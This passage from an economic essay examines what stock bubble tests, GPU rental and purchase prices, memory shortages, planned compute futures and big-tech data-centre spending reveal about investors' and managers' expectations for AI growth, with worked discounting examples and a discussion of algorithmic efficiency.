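Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future payments cannot justify. The joint hypothesis problem makes this part hard to measure, so many researchers examine the shape of the price path instead. They use a version of the equation for shocks to mineral prices, in which a coefficient of 1 means that the price wanders with no tendency to return to a trend. Above 1, each rise tends to lead to a larger one, and they call the price explosive.

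Sarkar and Wells applied such tests to 12 large technology and chip companies. A standard test, which assumes constant volatility, found explosive behaviour in 11 of the 12 between 2022 and 2026. When they allowed volatility to change, the number fell to six. Episodes at Alphabet, TSMC and the memory-chip maker Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended. The NASDAQ index showed no explosive behaviour between 2020 and 2026, although the same method found it between 1995 and 2000.

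An explosive price is not necessarily too high. According to the test, Nvidia's bubble began in November 2023, after the company announced surprisingly good earnings, and ended in September 2024. In November 2024, two months after the bubble supposedly burst, the shares cost about $147, eight times their price in January 2023.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show how common such false alarms could be. (Neither Chen wrote the insurance model above.) They simulated share prices in an economy with no bubble, where a new technology temporarily speeds up dividend growth. A standard bubble test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 93% when applied to share prices and in 100% when applied to prices relative to dividends.

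They then estimated how much productivity, computer investment and patents could explain the real NASDAQ index, and tested the unexplained part for explosive growth. The internet boom still looked explosive between December 1999 and March 2000, but the AI rally of 2020 to 2025 did not. Among individual companies, Tesla and Apple still showed signs of a bubble.

This result is reassuring but not conclusive. If overexcited investors give companies cheap money to spend on data centres, computer investment rises, and the method treats that rise as a sound reason for high share prices. It could therefore remove part of a bubble before testing for one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result limits how much explosive behaviour remains but does not prove there is no speculation.

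Both studies find no bubble in the NASDAQ index as a whole, but they disagree about individual companies. Wang and Chen also expect any bubble to be confined to parts of the market. They think revenue supports the valuations of the large chip and cloud companies fairly well, and see more danger in private laboratories, speculative data-centre projects and companies that sell AI applications at thin margins. Their paper proposes tests but does not carry them out, so this is their reading of the evidence.

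In Caballero's model, an over-optimistic boom can permanently increase the economy's capital stock, so high share prices may help cause growth as well as forecast it.

### Who investors expect to lose

A Treasury bond yield is one number for the whole economy, but investors set separate prices for thousands of companies. Comparing those prices removes some of the influences that make yields hard to interpret. Interest rates and recession fears affect most companies, so if shares in freight brokers fall by 15% while shares in railways do not move, the cause is probably specific to brokers. Armen Alchian identified the hydrogen bomb's fuel by comparing share prices in a similar way. Freight, finance and property-broker shares fell on fears of AI early in 2026, and that was a more specific forecast than any bond yield could provide.

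Share prices are a weaker guide to which occupations investors expect AI to harm, because they depend on expected profits and not on wages. Suppose a call-centre company earns 100 million dollars a year, spends 70 million on wages and 20 million on other costs, and keeps 10 million as profit. AI then halves the wage bill by replacing workers. If the company can keep its prices, its profit rises to 45 million. If competitors make the same savings and force it to cut prices until its revenue falls by 35 million, profit stays at 10 million. If clients use AI themselves, the company closes. Its share price could rise, stay the same or collapse, but in every case many of its workers lose their jobs.

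Share prices are also a poor guide to when the change will come. Suppose investors want a return five percentage points higher than the growth rate of a company's profits. If they become certain that the company will close in ten years, its shares should fall by about 61%. If they expect it to close in 24 years, the shares should fall by about 30%. But a 50% chance of closure in ten years would also lower the price by about 30%. The company's bonds could help distinguish these two cases, since a bond that matures in 15 years should lose value only if investors think the company might close before then.

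## What chip prices and data-centre spending reveal

The share price of an AI company can reflect profits decades away, but the machines used to earn those profits last only a few years. Most of these machines are graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train and run AI models. Companies can buy GPUs or rent them by the hour, and investors follow both prices to gauge demand for AI.

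### Why a chip's price looks only a few years ahead

Suppose a chip earns its owner 10,000 dollars a year in rent for five years and is then worthless. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth 37,908 dollars today. If buyers learn that the rent will triple from the third year, the chip's value more than doubles, to 79,013 dollars. If they learn that the rent will triple only from the sixth year, its value stays the same, because the chip will be worthless by then.

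Suppose a barrel of oil earns its owner 50 dollars after extraction costs, and owners expect that to last. If they learn that it will earn 150 dollars in year six, they can leave it in the ground until then. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, those future earnings are worth 84.67 dollars today, so no owner will sell now if the barrel's earnings would be lower than that.

| When income triples | Value of the chip today | Value of the barrel today |
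|---|---|---|
| Never | $37,908 | $50.00 |
| Year 3 | $79,013 | $112.70 |
| Year 5 | $50,326 | $93.14 |
| Year 6 | $37,908 | $84.67 |
| Year 10 | $37,908 | $57.83 |

Discounting also limits how long it is worth holding oil in anticipation of a higher price. At a 10% discount rate, waiting for the price to triple is profitable only if the tripling is less than about eleven and a half years away. At 3%, the limit is 37 years. A lower discount rate makes no difference for the chip, because it yields nothing to sell in year six.

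The owner could store the chip unused until year six, but it would then compete with much better ones. Manufacturers bring out a new generation every 18 to 24 months, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), so three or four would have appeared by then. Anyone who expects a boom in year six does better to buy new chips in year five. Factories can also make more chips given a few years' notice, which is not true of oil fields. News of much better chips can even lower the price of today's, although better chips would probably bring transformative AI closer.

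Actual chip prices are consistent with a short useful life. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, put the price of an H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, at 25,000 to 35,000 dollars in July. In mid-October, renting one cost 2.74 dollars an hour, according to a transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, a chip that never stood idle would bring in about 24,000 dollars a year. If half of this went on the server, electricity and idle hours, 12,000 dollars would remain. Three years of that income are worth about 29,800 dollars at a 10% discount rate. Five years of income that starts at 12,000 dollars and falls by a quarter each year are worth about 29,200. Under either assumption, a buyer can justify the price without any view about the years after 2031.

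### Rental prices since 2023

During a shortage in 2023, the price of an H100 rose from about 25,000 dollars to more than 40,000. Supply then caught up, and by late 2025 the chip was far cheaper to rent than at its launch. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon cut its rental price by about 44% in June 2025. Companies were buying more chips than ever, so treating the falling price as a forecast could have led an observer to conclude wrongly that enthusiasm for AI was fading.

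Rental prices then began to rise. A one-year contract for an H100 cost 1.70 dollars an hour in October 2025 and 2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, and providers had sold out of capacity to rent without a contract. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the research firm SemiAnalysis links the surge to demand for Anthropic's models and for open-weight ones, and reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from 9 billion to more than 25 billion dollars in one quarter. Customers wanted to use existing AI models, and there were too few chips to run them.

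*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that providers advertise. The table shows the median hourly price for chips of different ages.

| Year the chip came out | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The oldest chips lost 40% of their rental value in two years, as expected of machines near the end of their useful lives. Chips from 2020 to 2023 became slightly more expensive, so a shortage can lengthen a chip's working life. The jump in the first row overstates the price rise for any one chip, because the models on offer become more powerful over time.

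The investor Tunguz found that the rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 chip more than doubled in six weeks of spring 2026, from 2.31 to 4.95 dollars, and that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in that price. This is weak evidence of a link between releases and prices, because releases had become so frequent that almost any jump would fall near one. If the link is real, the most likely cause is that people started using the new models immediately, which could raise prices without changing anyone's view of the 2040s.

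Rental prices are also harder to measure than Treasury yields, which are difficult to interpret but easy to observe. In the week when the transaction index put the H100 at 2.74 dollars, the median advertised price was 3.53 dollars. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at 9.52 dollars an hour, far above Sarı's median for new chips that month.

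### The memory shortage of 2026

AI servers also need large amounts of memory, and their makers compete for it with phone and computer makers. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more this year, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. It expects shipments of phones priced under 200 dollars to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

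Prices can rise this sharply without anyone changing their mind about the distant future. A new memory factory takes years to build, so for now buyers are bidding for a nearly fixed supply. If a 1% rise in price reduces the amount they want by 0.35%, the figure Smith uses for oil, then a 10% increase in demand with no extra supply raises the price by about 31%. A fire at a large factory could have the same effect. Once new factories open, the price can fall even if demand for AI is still growing.

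IDC's figures are therefore good evidence that AI companies are buying a lot of memory now, but they give almost no indication of whether those companies expect 3% or 30% growth in the 2040s.

### Forward contracts

Chip renters can fix a price for years ahead, much as buyers of oil and gas do with futures. SemiAnalysis describes rental terms ranging from no commitment to five years. If a one-year contract costs 2.40 dollars an hour and a two-year contract costs 2.10, the implied price for the second year is about 1.80. In April 2026 the data company Silicon Data began publishing forward prices calculated in roughly this way, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

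A post on a forum of CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, explains how to interpret prices for later delivery. If they are higher than today's, traders may expect demand to grow or shortages to persist. If they are lower, traders may expect more supply or weaker demand. Each pattern therefore has at least two explanations, and one of them, a change in supply, has nothing to do with how useful AI will be.

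The exchange operator CME plans futures on the rental prices of the H100 and B200 chips. Each contract would cover 730 hours, a month's use of one chip, and contracts would run up to 36 months ahead, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. CME had hoped to start in October 2026, but the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading cannot begin before early 2027. The regulator worries that rental prices are opaque and that a few dominant suppliers could manipulate them, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's chief executive has complained about the delay because the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar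 product.

Even a busy futures market would cover prices only until about 2030. *AI Token Futures Market* doubts that such a market would work well even a year ahead, since the chip named in a contract may be obsolete by the delivery date. Nvidia also sells more than 80% of high-end AI chips, so their price depends heavily on what it decides to charge.

### Spending on data centres

The largest technology companies have made commitments that last much longer than a chip. Wachter and Wachter added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

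| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billions of dollars | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The shares are somewhat too high, because these companies also build abroad. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will total about 1 trillion dollars worldwide in 2026, including just under 600 billion in the United States. The American portion is about 1.9% of the country's GDP, still more than the roughly 1.5% that telecommunications companies spent at the peak of their boom in the late 1990s.

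According to Goldman Sachs, professional analysts expected the five companies' spending to grow by about 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025, and it grew by more than 50% each year. If people who follow these companies for a living underestimated growth by that much twelve months ahead, shareholders' views about 2040 are probably not very precise either.

By late October 2026 the same five companies had committed more than 3 trillion dollars to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and some unrelated items, and includes leases of up to 30 years. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun grew from 92.7 billion dollars in June 2025 to 196.6 billion in March 2026.

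A 30-year data-centre lease is weak evidence of confidence about the 2050s, because most of its present value comes from earlier payments. At a 10% discount rate, the first ten years of equal payments make up 65% of the present value and the last ten only about 10%. A data centre can also house several generations of chips, and a tenant who no longer needs it may find someone else who does. So a tenant who signs is betting that people will want plenty of computing in the 2030s, which is also likely if the economy grows at 2%.

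A company that expected transformative AI would have a further reason to sign a fixed-rent lease, because it is similar to borrowing at a fixed rate before interest rates rise. But a company would sign the same lease if it only wanted to secure a site with a power connection before its rivals.

### From spending to expected growth

Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want a 15% return on AI equipment and that it loses a quarter of its value each year. A company that spends $100 on equipment must then earn about $40 a year from it at first. To justify the $755 billion of spending forecast for 2026, AI would need to bring in about $300 billion a year, or roughly 1% of American GDP. That is a lot of new business, but far less than an industrial revolution would produce.

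In their model, companies add equipment until the last unit just covers its cost, so the amount they want is proportional to its productivity. If managers believe that AI equipment has become twice as productive, they want twice as much of it. An observer can therefore use spending to infer how much more productive managers believe the equipment has become.

In 2022 the five companies spent 155 billion dollars. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, they owned 620 billion dollars' worth. Suppose productivity then rose by a factor m. In the first year the companies replace what has worn out and expand their stock to m times its old size, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Their total spending is

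620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

Spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives an m of about 2.7. If 2027 spending only matched 2026 spending, m would be 2.4. If half of 2022 spending went on warehouses and offices, and spending on those stayed at the same level, m would be about 4.4. The estimate is rough, but on these assumptions managers must believe that AI equipment has become at least twice as productive.

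The AI sector made up about 3% of the economy before the boom, so this adds only 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two possible further jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% probability.

| Further jumps | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Added to annual growth, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 5% | 8% | 0.8 points |
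| One ("transformative") | 50% | 20% | 19% | 2.8 points |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58% | 39% | 8.3 points |

Spending data support only the first row. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty and because the resulting range covers many industry forecasts. The 58% figure depends on that choice, so spending alone does not imply it. Even in the "singularity", growth falls well short of the 30% a year that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish required.

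Wachter and Wachter derive their figure of about 7% for long-run annual growth from share prices. American shares had a dividend yield of 1.06% in May 2026, so if investors want a real return of about 8%, dividends have to grow by roughly 7% a year. They attribute this growth to the AI sector, which would need a 4% chance each year of another jump after 2030. The 8% is the 30-year TIPS yield plus an assumed 5 points for risk. With 3 points for risk, growth would be about 4.6% and the yearly chance of a jump under 3%. Share buybacks also make dividends per share grow faster than total profits, so 7% is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

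### Spending out of rivalry

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as managers were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They also cite a 1980 argument by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that companies in a winner-takes-all race spend more in total than makes sense for them as a group.

Suppose two companies each own 100 data centres and together serve the whole market. Each believes the other will fail, and builds another 100 to take over its customers. An observer who saw the total rise from 200 to 400 would conclude that managers expected demand to double, even though neither company expected it to grow.

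Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, telling investors in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Managers who think this way may build data centres that will probably lose money, because they expect to lose more by falling behind.

Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as though it had no rivals. The implied productivity increase ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. This doesn't show whether rivalry or optimism explains the spending, because in the example above each company also doubles its own data centres. Telling them apart would take evidence on what each company expects the others to do. Spending could also understate managers' expectations if they are cautious or hold back supply to keep prices high.

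### Better algorithms

All these inferences treat chips and data centres as a measure of progress in AI, but a company can also train better models on the chips it has. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. In an earlier outside estimate, Ho and colleagues put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, December 2025).

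At that pace, a task that takes 600 chip-hours today would take 100 in a year and about 17 in two years. Chip prices could rise or fall as a result. If AI work became six times cheaper and customers bought ten times as much, companies would need 67% more chips. If customers bought only three times as much, companies would need half as many, and rental prices could collapse during a period of very fast progress.

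Forecasters of mineral scarcity made a similar mistake when they counted deposits and underrated new methods of extraction, such as froth flotation for copper and horizontal drilling for shale gas. Chips are like the deposits, and algorithms are like the methods of extraction. But better mining delayed the scarcity that forecasters expected, whereas better algorithms bring transformative AI closer. Forecasts that extrapolate the number of chips will therefore tend to date transformative AI too late.

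However, Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. Some data-centre spending therefore pays for the search for better algorithms, much as an oil company's budget pays for exploration as well as pumping. Company accounts rarely show how much of the spending goes to this research.
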